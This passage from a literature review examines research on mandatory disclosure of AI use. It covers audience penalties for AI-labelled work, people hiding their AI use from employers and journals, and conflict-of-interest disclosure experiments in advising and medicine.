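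Two of these changes had effects that did not replicate. Alien characters reduced the penalty in one experiment but not when it was repeated. Humanising the AI increased the penalty in one experiment, but not in a repeat or in a third experiment that humanised the AI more strongly. These failed replications are a reason for caution about single experiments elsewhere in this field. Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, quotes Raj calling the result "really sticky".

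Presenting the AI as a person's tool did not reduce the penalty either. The final experiment used five prize-winning short stories from 2018 to 2022, which people had presumably written without AI. Readers who thought AI had written the stories rated them 0.39 points lower than readers who thought a person had written them alone, and so did readers who thought a person had written them with AI's help. On this evidence, a novelist who admits to some AI help loses as much in readers' ratings as one who admits that AI wrote the book.

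Perceived authenticity accounted for the drop in every experiment that measured it. Readers thought work labeled as AI-written was less authentic, and the label had no significant effect once the researchers controlled for this. The drop is hard to attribute entirely to stigma. If readers want a poem partly to hear from someone who has felt what it describes, learning that AI wrote it is relevant even though the words are the same.

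### Labels on messages

In the experiments described so far, the label reflected on an identifiable person, or at least an author. The European and New York rules put the label on a message, and readers may have no particular person in mind when they see it. In that case, the important outcomes are whether readers believe the message and act on it.

In *Me vs. the machine?*, two groups saw the same ChatGPT-written advice, but one group thought that another online worker had written it. The group that knew ChatGPT had written it rated the advice as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic, and was less inclined to recommend following it.

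News labels have a similar effect on belief. In two 2022 experiments with more than 4,000 participants, Luca Cian and colleagues found that the tag "AI-generated" cut trust in a story by 7 to 14 percentage points whether the story was true or false, Cian writes for UVA Darden. Such a label does not help readers tell true stories from false ones. It leaves them better informed about the news only if AI-written stories are false more often than others, and a publisher loses readers' trust even when its AI-assisted reporting is accurate.

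Even so, 94 per cent of news readers in a survey by the non-profit Trusting News wanted to know when journalists used AI, and 92 per cent wanted proof that a human had checked the result. Cian, who cites the survey, therefore advises newsrooms to replace the bare AI label with an explanation of what AI did and who reviewed it.

There is little evidence that explaining how AI was used preserves trust. Trusting News' *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* reports that trust fell in comparisons of different disclosures, and that explaining why and how AI was used, and who supervised it, did not reassure people enough to offset the effect of learning about it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), a small experiment, was more encouraging. Its 40 participants read political and lifestyle stories with no disclosure, one line of disclosure or a detailed one, and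 not every disclosure lowered trust. It still describes a trade-off between readers' wish for more transparency and their trust in the story.

AI labels seem to affect persuasion differently from belief in news reports. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues had about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written the text, some that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that shift or how accurate people thought the message was. The accuracy result is at odds with the news experiments. Perhaps the word "expert" offset the word "AI". It may also matter that readers can weigh an argument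 for themselves but have to take a reported event on trust.

If the finding holds, an honest campaigner loses little by labelling AI-written arguments and so has little reason to hide AI use under a mandate. But a label that changes no minds also does little for the voters lawmakers hoped to protect from AI-generated propaganda. Knowing who wrote something may still be valuable in itself.

### Audiences that use AI for the same work

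The clearest evidence that the penalty depends on who is judging comes from a study of software engineers. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to review identical code and varied only what they were told about how it was written. Reviewers who believed the author had used AI rated that person's competence 9 per cent lower, and the drop was larger when the author was a woman or an older worker. Reif and colleagues found no such difference by age or gender among their fictional employees, so it remains unclear whether a mandate would harm some groups more than others.

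The engineers worked at a large Chinese technology company where 41 per cent of reviewers had adopted AI. Reviewers who hadn't adopted AI marked AI users down by 0.46 standard deviations, while reviewers who had adopted it marked them down by a negligible 0.02.

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (November 2026) tested the effect of disclosure on 447 Microsoft engineers in late 2025, 97.8 per cent of whom used AI to write code. Each reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly varied the author's job title and whether the accompanying note said the author had used AI. The AI note lowered ratings of the author's competence by a statistically insignificant 0.07 standard deviations, and the margin of error excludes a penalty as large as the average of 0.31 in the Chinese company. A junior title lowered ratings about five times as much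 as the AI note, so the reviewers were not ignoring labels altogether.

A rough calculation suggests that different rates of AI adoption could explain the difference between the two results. If non-adopters impose a penalty of 0.46 and adopters one of 0.02, the average penalty should be about 0.28 in a workforce with 41 per cent adopters, close to the observed 0.31. With 97.8 per cent adopters, it should be about 0.03, well within Microsoft's margin of error. The calculation assumes that later adopters will judge like early ones. But early adopters probably liked AI to begin with, and an engineer whose employer insists on it may go on resenting colleagues who use it.

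The Microsoft result also has weaknesses. The researchers did not highlight the note or check that people had read it. Reviewers mentioned AI in 28 of 238 written comments on code with the AI note and in 7 of 236 on code without it, so some noticed the note, but perhaps many did not. Every engineer saw both kinds of note and may have tried to be even-handed, although Niszczota and Grützner's participants also saw every kind of worker and still punished AI users heavily. Microsoft sells AI coding tools, so its staff are an unusual audience.

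How much the AI did may also matter. The Microsoft note named a person as author and AI as an aid, which leaves the person answerable for the code. Leysen and colleagues found a similar distinction when AI reviewers rated scientific papers. Across 23,652 reviews, stating that AI had helped with writing, code or research advice did not significantly change any reviewer's ratings. Stating that AI had planned and run the experiments as a research agent, with the authors reviewing each step, significantly lowered ratings from three of the six reviewers.

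They then simulated a conference that accepts the top 27.4 per cent of papers on one AI reviewer's ratings, and added a disclosure of agentic use to one accepted paper at a time. Where the fall in ratings was significant, disclosure led to the rejection of 8 to 18 per cent of the accepted papers, beyond those that a second review would have rejected anyway. A modest discount can get a paper rejected because many papers score close to the acceptance threshold. The simulation assumes that nobody else discloses agentic use. If every author who had used an agent disclosed it, the discount would apply to many papers at once and change the ranking less, so an honest author's loss depends partly on how many others disclose.

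Studies of human readers have produced conflicting results on where that line falls. Leysen and colleagues cite work in which readers discounted AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing. They also cite a study in which machine-learning experts who knew how each version of a paper's abstract was produced rated all the versions higher than experts who had to guess, and most often chose the AI-edited one. But the proofreading disclosure still lowered trust, and the prize-winning stories were marked down as much for AI help as for AI authorship. Fiction readers may care more than scientists do about whose words they are reading.

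### From strangers in a story to people with something at stake

Most of these ratings come from online participants judging fictitious people. These experiments probably exaggerate the penalty, because participants know almost nothing about the person except the AI use, and cannot miss it. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants rated fictitious family doctors as less warm and less competent when an advertisement said they used AI, and were less willing to book an appointment. Patients who have seen the same doctor for ten years have better evidence to judge by than an advertisement. Reif told Dolan that the effect might be weaker for an employee with a long-standing reputation for hard work, and Schilke and Reimann likewise caution that they measured trust in strangers.

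Vignettes may understate the penalty for disclosing AI use. Schilke and Reimann expect a larger penalty where the stakes are higher or where the AI use affects the audience repeatedly, as a manager's habits affect a team. The two experiments that involved real money also suggest that people act on their disapproval, since managers let AI use influence a choice that affected their pay and strangers spent their own money to punish it, though the sums were tiny.

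In their only test involving money, Raj and colleagues asked readers whether they would give up a 10-cent bonus to read another sample, and the AI label made no detectable difference. But the plain label had not significantly lowered readers' ratings in that experiment either, so the experiment is a poor test of whether low ratings lead to lost sales.

The evidence from real decisions mixes disclosure with other things. Isley and colleagues found that admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they recognised as AI-written, but those applicants had broken a ban and disclosed nothing, so the result is better evidence of a penalty for being caught than of a penalty for honest disclosure. Luo and Dawson interviewed academics who described docking marks for AI use that was permitted and declared, but 33 interviews can't show how common this is. The direction of the experimental results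 probably carries over to real classrooms and offices, at least where the audience doesn't use AI for the same work, but the evidence doesn't justify applying the figures of 16 to 20 per cent there.

### Whether the penalty fades as AI use spreads

If only non-users penalise disclosure, the problem should fade as more people use AI. Several results point that way. Adopters at the Chinese company showed a negligible penalty, Microsoft's engineers showed no detectable one, and frequent AI users in Reif and colleagues' experiments judged other users more kindly. Niszczota and Grützner found that regular users of AI models raised the punishment less steeply as a worker's AI use increased. Knowing a lot about the models, or liking technology in general, made no such difference. First-hand use may be necessary to change how people judge others.

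Schilke and Reimann's 2026 account suggests why. If people start to doubt someone's commitment and sincerity because using AI seems unusual, those doubts may never arise once AI use is ordinary, even among people who would have misgivings if they thought about it.

Other evidence is less encouraging. In Schilke and Reimann's original experiments, a favourable attitude to technology reduced the penalty without removing it, and Reimann told Ober that it persisted among people who used AI frequently. Raj and colleagues found that the penalty didn't differ consistently with familiarity with AI tools. Their results over time don't show a decline either. *Art-ificial Intelligence* (2023), an early paper by the same three researchers, found that disclosure had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories, but their later experiments, some with better AI-written prose, found a penalty for stories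 too. The study of family doctors found a stronger effect among younger participants, although one might have expected them to mind least.

The software company Atlassian, which has a commercial interest in AI at work, ran an experiment with 961 American office workers. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend a colleague for a high-profile project if the colleague had disclosed using AI, even though the work was identical. It also suggests that secrecy about AI may be fading faster than the stigma around using it.

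Nearly all of this evidence compares different people at one point in time. To show that the penalty is fading, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment on similar people several years apart. Raj and colleagues came closest, covering 15 months. The comparisons suggest that the penalty will fade unevenly. Engineers who all use the same coding assistant have little reason to look down on each other for it. A patient or someone reading a poem may want a person's attention for its own sake, and may still want it even if they use a chatbot every day.

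Concealment could also slow the change. If people hide their AI use because it looks unusual, it will keep looking unusual, and those who disclose will keep being penalized. A mandate that most people obeyed could end this by showing teachers and managers how common AI use already is. Schilke and Reimann suggest pairing a mandate with firm enforcement, so that honest people are not the only ones penalized, and with a campaign that presents AI use as a normal part of the job. None of these experiments tested such a campaign. Raj and colleagues found that giving readers articles praising AI's abilities did not reduce the penalty, but that result may not apply to a campaign showing people that most of their colleagues use AI.

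## Experiments and records on people who hide AI use

People have a reason to hide AI use only if they expect a penalty for disclosing it. Reif and colleagues found that audiences think less of employees who use AI, and that AI users expect this. What people then do is harder to study, because anyone who hides AI use well leaves no trace. Some researchers have set up tasks in which they can observe the AI use directly. Others have used the wording of millions of papers to estimate how much AI use scientists leave undeclared.

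### A mock job application with a disclosure rule

The most direct test is *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation*, a set of three studies with 1,678 applicants and 477 evaluators. Applicants had a financial incentive to do well on a short mock job application. Using AI could improve the application, but people who knew about it might think less of the applicant.

When the researchers required applicants to disclose AI use, visible use fell substantially, partly because some applicants kept using AI while avoiding both disclosure and detection. Human resources professionals then rated the applications without knowing that AI had helped with any of them, and they rated the hidden users highest. As knowledge of the trade-off spread, nearly twice as many applicants chose to hide their AI use.

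An employer who hired this way would tend to pick the people who had broken its rule. Hiding didn't necessarily make the applications better, since applicants chose whether to hide, and those who did may have been better writers or more practised with AI.

The near doubling is the closest thing in this research to evidence that a penalty causes concealment, since applicants changed their behaviour when they knew more about the consequences. But applicants who learned about the trade-off found out both that admitting AI use lowers approval and that AI helps. Knowing that AI helps could tempt people to use it secretly even if the penalty were small, so fear of disapproval may explain only part of the increase.

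The stakes also differed from those of a real application. Someone who breaks the rules of a mock application risks losing a small payment, while a real applicant could lose the job if the employer found out later. But a real job is worth far more than the payment, so the temptation to break the rules is also greater.

### When workers cannot hide

In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) ran an experiment in which workers could not hide their use of AI. He hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork, an online labour market, to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories such as "bear" and "oven". For each image, workers chose a category and then saw an AI model's recommendation. If the two differed, they could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. They knew that the model was right 85 per cent of the time.

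The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of workers would be invited back at double the rate, based partly on a score from a human resources specialist. The specialist saw how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for two-thirds of the workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told every worker what the specialist would see, and that the specialist would judge them only on how accurate they were likely to be at the same AI-assisted task.

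| | AI use private | AI use visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when worker and AI disagreed | 64% | 56% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | about 56% (no significant change) |
| Correct after seeing it | 79.1% | 76.4% |

Over 50 images, workers whose AI use was visible switched answers about two fewer times and made one or two more mistakes than workers whose AI use was private. They spent about two seconds longer on each first answer, but those answers were no more accurate, and they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their gains from the AI matched those in a simulation where Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the switches made by workers whose AI use was private.

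In Almog's simple model, a worker who cares only about accuracy should switch to the AI's answer whenever their confidence in their own is below the AI's, here 85 per cent. A worker who expects the evaluator to mark down switching will switch only at a lower level of confidence. To see how harsh evaluators might be, Almog asked returning workers to score other workers' profiles, and paid them partly according to the accuracy of the worker they were later paired with. They added one point for each extra percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI reliance. In the model, a worker who faced evaluators like these would switch only when less than 49 per cent sure of their own answer, and so would knowingly keep many answers that were less likely to be right than the AI's.

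One group of workers was also told that the specialist had heard about their strong track record, but this did not reduce the effect. Some said the praise raised expectations, so they used less AI to try to meet them. This makes it less likely that a good reputation will protect people who disclose, a possibility that experiments with fictitious strangers had left open.

These workers avoided AI rather than concealing their use of it, since the employer's system recorded every switch. Almog's experiment therefore resembles a disclosure mandate that nobody can break. It shows that an evaluator who wants accurate work could get less accurate work under perfect enforcement if workers don't trust the evaluator to look only at accuracy.

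Almog's study also produced some unplanned evidence on concealment. He had intended to state in workers' public feedback whether they had used AI more or less than average. His university's ethics committee worried that this might harm workers, so he asked them whether they wanted the information included. About 30 per cent asked him to remove it, so he left it out for everyone. He had reminded these workers that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, which probably raised the number who objected, but most still accepted its inclusion.

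### Managers who cannot tell

In many offices, unlike on Almog's platform, managers see only the finished work. In *GPT Adoption and the Impact of Disclosure Policies*, Yang, Restrepo Amariles and colleagues (2025) report a survey experiment, completed by 92 managers, on the use of ChatGPT in legal, audit and advisory work at consulting firms. The managers could not spot undisclosed AI use. They rated work done with ChatGPT more highly, but thought the analyst had put in less effort once they knew ChatGPT had been used.

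Managers may be right to give less credit for effort, because a tool that saves time does reduce effort. But this gives analysts a reason to hide their AI use, especially in a business that charges for time. If managers cannot recognise AI-assisted work, they have almost no chance of detecting it by reading it. The rule from the economic models implies that even a large fine would then do little unless the firm has other evidence, such as software logs. However, Yang and colleagues studied managers and did not observe whether analysts hid their AI use.

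### Creators who expect a label

Designers who expect a label may keep using AI but contribute less themselves. In *The Indirect Disclosure Effect*, Jussupow and colleagues first asked design students to make two images about beauty with an AI image generator. The researchers told them to assume that viewers would know AI had been used for the second image but not the first.

When students expected no label, many tried to make the image pass as human work. Twelve aimed for realistic details, compared with one when they expected a label, and ten took care to remove the AI's mistakes, compared with none. When they expected a label, 16 tried something surreal or imaginative, compared with three, and four deliberately showed the AI's flaws. So people may disguise AI use when no rule requires them to disclose it, and an unavoidable label makes the disguise pointless.

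Every student made the unlabelled image first, so practice or fatigue could explain some of the difference. In the next experiment, Jussupow and colleagues randomly assigned working designers to expect a label or no label, and a panel of either laypeople or people experienced with AI images. With a lay panel, designers who expected a label wrote prompts with 31.9 per cent fewer words and reported 13.9 per cent less effort, according to Rhine-Main Universities' *When Transparency Changes Creativity* (2026). With an experienced panel, the effects were small and not statistically significant.

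Expecting a label also changed the images that students made. Lay judges found these images more original but less appealing, whether or not the judges knew about the AI. The usual experiment on the disclosure penalty keeps the work fixed, so it can't capture this effect. In practice, people who know they will have to disclose may produce different work, and audiences may then penalize them for the work as well as for the label.

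*The Indirect Disclosure Effect* attributes the loss of effort to a fear that audiences won't recognise the human contribution. The evidence for that motive is mixed. Jussupow and colleagues had predicted that designers would expect a label to lower ratings of creativity and experienced judges to be kinder than laypeople, but the results did not support this. The designers put in less effort, but it is unclear whether they did so because they expected lower ratings.

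### Seventy-six papers

The largest record of what people do under a real disclosure rule comes from scientific publishing. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers the rules of 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of more than 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. In January 2025, 3,556 journals required authors to disclose AI use, 27 banned it and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no rule at the other 1,529.

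He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for statements that the authors had used AI to help with writing, and found 76. The share of papers with such a statement rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, but they estimate that AI use in that quarter was about 40 times as common as disclosure.

These numbers are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The 0.1 per cent is disclosures as a share of all papers, including those whose authors didn't use AI. The one in 40 is disclosures as a share of estimated AI use. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites two more figures from earlier research.

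| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Papers that disclosed AI help with writing | All 75,172 full-text papers since 2023 |
| 0.43% | The same | All full-text papers from the first quarter of 2025 |
| About 1 in 40 (2.5%) | The same | Estimated AI-assisted papers in that quarter |
| 2.5% | Articles with any AI disclosure | More than 2,000 medical education articles |
| 81% | Researchers who use AI for some research task | 816 researchers surveyed in 2024 |

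The two figures of 2.5 per cent match only by chance. Medical education articles disclosed AI use several times as often as papers in He and Bu's sample, perhaps because researchers in that field are more careful, or because the search covered any use of AI, not just help with writing.

None of these figures is a rate of concealment, because leaving out AI use counts as concealment only when disclosure is required. Some papers in He and Bu's sample appeared in journals without a disclosure rule. He and Bu know which journals had rules in 2025 but not when each rule began, so other papers may have appeared before their journal adopted one. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* notes that many rules exempt AI used only for language editing. A few journals collect the declaration through the submission system or a cover letter, where readers never see it. The true compliance rate is probably higher than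 one in 40, though only a very large correction would make it high.

### How researchers estimate undisclosed use

He and Bu's main method estimates the mix of human and AI writing in a large group of abstracts by finding the proportions that best fit the adjectives used. Suppose "intricate" appears in 1 per cent of human abstracts and 11 per cent of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3 per cent of this month's abstracts, then about a fifth of them look AI-written, because four fifths of 1 plus one fifth of 11 makes 3. The actual method uses all the adjectives at once.

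They checked the result in several ways, including by projecting word frequencies forward from 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected them, and measuring how far later frequencies exceeded the projection. The monthly estimates from this method had a correlation of 0.979 with those from the main one. The correlation was lower (0.657) for ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, perhaps because it flags only text it scores as very likely to be AI-written and so misses light editing.

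Methods that all look for the same words can agree and still share the same errors. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can both resemble AI writing. People may also pick up chatbot vocabulary from reading chatbot output, which would raise the estimate even if nobody used AI on the paper. The method can't tell light polishing from a paper that AI wrote outright, although journals treat the two very differently. It also misses AI help with ideas, code or analysis, because that help doesn't show in the wording. That is one reason why 81 per cent of surveyed researchers could say that they use AI while He and Bu's ratio implies a figure of around 17 per cent for the first quarter of 2025.

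The estimate applies to a group of papers and does not identify which of them had undisclosed AI use. An editor who wanted to enforce the rule would need a detector that judges single papers, and even with a good one, many of the papers it flags will be wrongly flagged when AI use is uncommon. Suppose a detector catches 80 per cent of AI-assisted papers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. Among 1,000 papers, 170 of them AI-assisted, it flags 136 correctly and about 42 wrongly, so nearly a quarter of the flagged papers are not AI-assisted. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted, it flags 16 correctly and 49 wrongly. Non-native speakers would probably be falsely accused disproportionately often.

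Surveys may undercount hidden AI use, since people who hide it from a manager may also hide it from a researcher. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), a study of how office workers learn to use AI, cites research in which people's reports of their own use were up to 40 per cent lower than their reports of other people's. Some of that gap may come from people overestimating others' use.

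### Why people say nothing

Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) presented the 76 papers as a likely result of worries about admitting ChatGPT use. He and Bu raise that possibility alongside unclear rules and unsettled norms, but their data cannot separate the three. The article also states that disclosure rates did not differ significantly between journals with and without a rule. He and Bu instead tested whether AI use grew faster in one group than the other, and it did not. On disclosure, they report only that two thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with AI rules. That is close to the share of journals that have such rules, so it gives no sign that a rule makes disclosure more likely, but 76 papers are too few to settle the question.

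There is plenty of evidence that people fear being judged. Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026), in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, asked people to describe work they had done with AI. One was wary of admitting AI's role: "Not that I'm not proud, but there is a stigma." Others worried that a plain label would hide their own contribution, and preferred to explain what they and the AI had each done. Stigma can also come from AI enthusiasts. A lecturer did not want to tell colleagues who "are in love with AI" about a failed experiment with it. The sample was small and consisted mostly of heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks, so the study shows what motives exist but not how common they are.

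Large surveys of workers are harder to interpret. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 61 per cent had avoided revealing AI use at work and 44 per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies. Someone who has pasted confidential files into a public chatbot has a good reason to hide it, even if nobody would think them lazy for using AI. A milder disclosure penalty would not make that person more forthcoming, but a promise of leniency for breaking the policy might.

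Slow approval of AI tools can also lead employees to use them secretly. In interviews about critical infrastructure, such as energy and transport, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) found that long planning cycles, regulation and cost delayed official tools, so employees used their own. Unofficial use continued even after approved tools arrived, which suggests that delay was not the only cause.

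People who do not disclose their AI use have often not been asked about it. The recruitment firm PeopleScout's *The Truth About AI in Job Applications* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of applicants who had used AI would not disclose it or were unsure, and that only 5 per cent of job changers had heard anything about AI from employers. Freelancers interviewed for *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) said that clients seldom gave written rules and conveyed at most "a general vibe". Of these freelancers, 39 per cent disclosed AI use only when a client asked, and 7 per cent would not disclose it at all. The best argument for a mandate is that the 39 per cent are not concealing their AI use and could disclose it honestly if clients asked about it in their contracts.

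Even where a rule exists, authors may not know what it covers. One reader of the Times Higher Education article, who uses voice-recognition software because of a disability, pointed out that this software and spellcheckers are also forms of AI. Authors also forget which parts of their work came from AI. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* describes an experiment in which people wrote and generated ideas with AI, then tried a week later to recall which parts had been theirs. They made substantial errors, most often when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. Authors may have to remember for much longer than a week, since a paper can take a year or more to write.

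A clearer form can help authors who are vague about their AI use or forget some of it. In a trial of DAISY, a form that walks authors through the ways they might have used AI, 31 academics wrote longer and more complete statements than they did unaided, and felt no less comfortable with them. But no editor or reviewer was waiting to judge these authors, so the trial can't show whether they would be as frank when a paper's acceptance was at stake.

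Confusion and forgetting explain little of the concealment in the mock job application. Applicants had just done the task and knew whether they had used AI, and some took steps to avoid detection. This shows that some people do hide AI use because they expect disapproval. In journals, a missing disclosure could also result from a weak rule or a poor memory, so we don't know how much nondisclosure comes from fear of reviewers.

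Weak enforcement is compatible with all these explanations. Authors who leave out the disclosure rarely face consequences, because a detector cannot prove the omission, so even slight worry or inconvenience is enough to make them leave it out. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* cites evidence that students overestimate their teachers' ability to detect AI writing. As long as students believe this, they have more reason to be honest.

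### Comparing a mandate with no mandate

Testing whether a mandate backfires requires comparing people who face one with similar people who don't, and few studies come close to doing this. Almog compared visible with private AI use, but nobody could hide their use. Jussupow and colleagues compared designers who did and did not expect a label, but the researchers controlled the label. He and Bu compared journals with and without rules, but journals choose whether to adopt a rule, and those that do may differ in other ways. Only the mock job application had a disclosure rule that applicants could break and a record of whether they did.

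It still leaves open whether the evaluators ended up knowing more or less than they would have without the rule. That depends on how they interpreted a missing disclosure, as it does for the teacher reading blank declarations and for journals. By He and Bu's estimates, about 170 of every 1,000 papers from the first quarter of 2025 had AI help, and about four disclosed it. A reader who assumed the rest were free of AI would be wrong about some 166 of them, while a reader who ignored the statements would miss four disclosures. With so little disclosure, a mandate can hardly help readers, and it can harm them mainly by making papers that disclose nothing look free of AI.

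When He and Bu checked journals' policies again in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. If researchers can establish the date each rule took effect, they can run a better test by comparing papers submitted just before and just after it, and by asking readers of those journals what they take a missing statement to mean.

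## Studies of conflict-of-interest disclosure in medicine and advice

A professional has a conflict of interest when their duty to a client clashes with their own gain, as when a doctor prescribes a drug whose maker pays her speaking fees. Rules on these conflicts are older than rules on AI disclosure, and researchers have tested them in laboratories, at a medical journal, and before and after new laws took effect. This research also shows that a mandate can backfire even when audiences don't punish honest disclosers.

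### Advice about a jar of coins

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, studied how advice changes when the client learns of the adviser's conflict of interest. Cain's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the experiment in full. At Carnegie Mellon University, 147 students played either advisers or clients. Clients saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed its value. A guess within 50 cents earned $5, and a guess more than $5 off earned nothing. Advisers could examine the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and sent the client a suggested value.

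Some advisers earned more when the client guessed accurately. Others earned more the further the client's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Some of these conflicted advisers sent their advice with no mention of how they were paid. For the rest, a note in large bold type under the suggestion told the client that the adviser gained from high guesses.

| Average per jar | Adviser gains from accuracy (disclosed) | Adviser gains from high guesses (hidden) | Adviser gains from high guesses (disclosed) |
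|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Client's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of client's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Client's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $3.32 more than they privately believed, and advisers with a disclosed conflict suggested $7.10 more. Clients who knew of the conflict discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more when making their guesses, but the suggestions had risen by $4. Clients therefore made larger errors and earned about a fifth less, while advisers earned more. The increase in errors was statistically significant, but the changes in earnings fell just short of significance.

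Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the client to discount the advice may exaggerate it to compensate. An adviser may also feel freer to give biased advice once the client has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore examined both mechanisms in further experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

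Clients find it hard to disregard a number once they have seen it. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the US population, after suggesting an answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. Some students read a warning that the suggestion came from someone trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

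Clients reacted too little to the disclosure, so stigma played no part in this backfire. If anything, the advisers who disclosed came out ahead, so they had no reason to hide the conflict. The mandate left clients worse protected even though every adviser obeyed it, so heavier fines for concealment would not have helped them.

In the coin experiment, students tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes close to the true value by accident. Clients who knew of the conflict guessed $18.14 on average, almost the true average of $18.16, but their guesses were so scattered that the typical error was larger. Cain describes a second experiment that avoided this problem, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. Each client kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on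 average. Advisers suggested about $204,000 when they had no conflict, $236,000 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,000 when they had to disclose it. Clients discounted the conflicted advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate, but disclosure affected earnings much as it had in the coin experiment.

Sah and Loewenstein (2014), in *Nothing to Declare*, repeated the finding in a task where the adviser knew the right answer. Advisers learned that 409 squares in a large grid held filled dots, while clients saw only nine squares. When clients knew that the adviser profited from high guesses, advisers overstated the number by 92 on average, compared with 29 when clients didn't know. Clients trusted the disclosed advice less but still overestimated the number by 100, compared with 14 without disclosure.

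Other laboratory experiments have found that disclosure helps, and some suggest that feedback, sanctions or professional norms reduce the harm. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that the favourable experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors with conflicts are often biased without knowing it, so patients who look for deliberate deception will not find it. Cain's thesis cites research in which many patients accepted that gifts might sway doctors in general, but few could imagine their own doctor being swayed.

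### Following advice one distrusts

A disclosure may also lead clients to follow advice even as it makes them stop trusting it. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain recruited 240 members of the public to a research truck in Pittsburgh and paired them as advisers and choosers. The chooser picked one of two dice lotteries while the adviser watched. Both could see the prizes, and 98 per cent of people in an earlier test preferred the first lottery. Most advisers got a roll of their own only if the chooser took the worse lottery. Some of these advisers had to disclose this in writing, ending "it is in my interest that you choose die B".

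The share of choosers who took the worse lottery was 42 per cent without disclosure and 76 per cent with it. Choosers who received the disclosure were less likely to think the adviser had put their interests first, less pleased with their choice, and more uncomfortable about turning the adviser down. Sah and colleagues compare this with giving money to a beggar whom one would have crossed the street to avoid. A disclosure meant as a warning can come across as a request for a favour. When the researchers raised the top prize to $50, the share taking the worse lottery rose from 30 per cent without disclosure to 75 per cent with it, so larger stakes did not make choosers more willing to reject the advice, though the prizes were still small compared with the stakes of a mortgage or an operation.

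The effect of disclosure depends partly on who delivers it. In a third experiment, 75 per cent of choosers took the worse lottery when the adviser disclosed the conflict, compared with 53 per cent when they read about it privately in their instructions. Choosers also felt less pressure when they could decide in private or change their minds later. But 53 per cent is still higher than the 42 and 30 per cent who took the worse lottery without disclosure in the first two experiments. The prizes differed a little, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that disclosing the conflict in the instructions left choosers better off than not disclosing it.

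Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2018), in *Insinuation Anxiety*, found in medical scenarios and a field experiment that disclosure can put social pressure on people to follow advice, because they worry that refusing it would look like an accusation. Disclosure can also raise trust. In Sah, Malaviya and Thompson's *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue* (2018), readers took a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and found the blogger more persuasive, although the effect weakened when they thought carefully about what the disclosure meant. *The paradox of disclosure* (Sah, 2023) treats the social pressure and the impression of expertise as separate processes. Through either one, advisers who disclose may gain influence over clients instead of being penalized.

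### Doctors who read the funding statement

Doctors do penalize research that a company has paid for. Aaron Kesselheim and eight colleagues tested this in an experiment published in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2012. According to The Incidental Economist's *How physicians use financial conflicts of interest disclosures*, they sent 269 specialists in internal medicine summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The summaries varied in how rigorous the trial was and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, or mentioned no funder.

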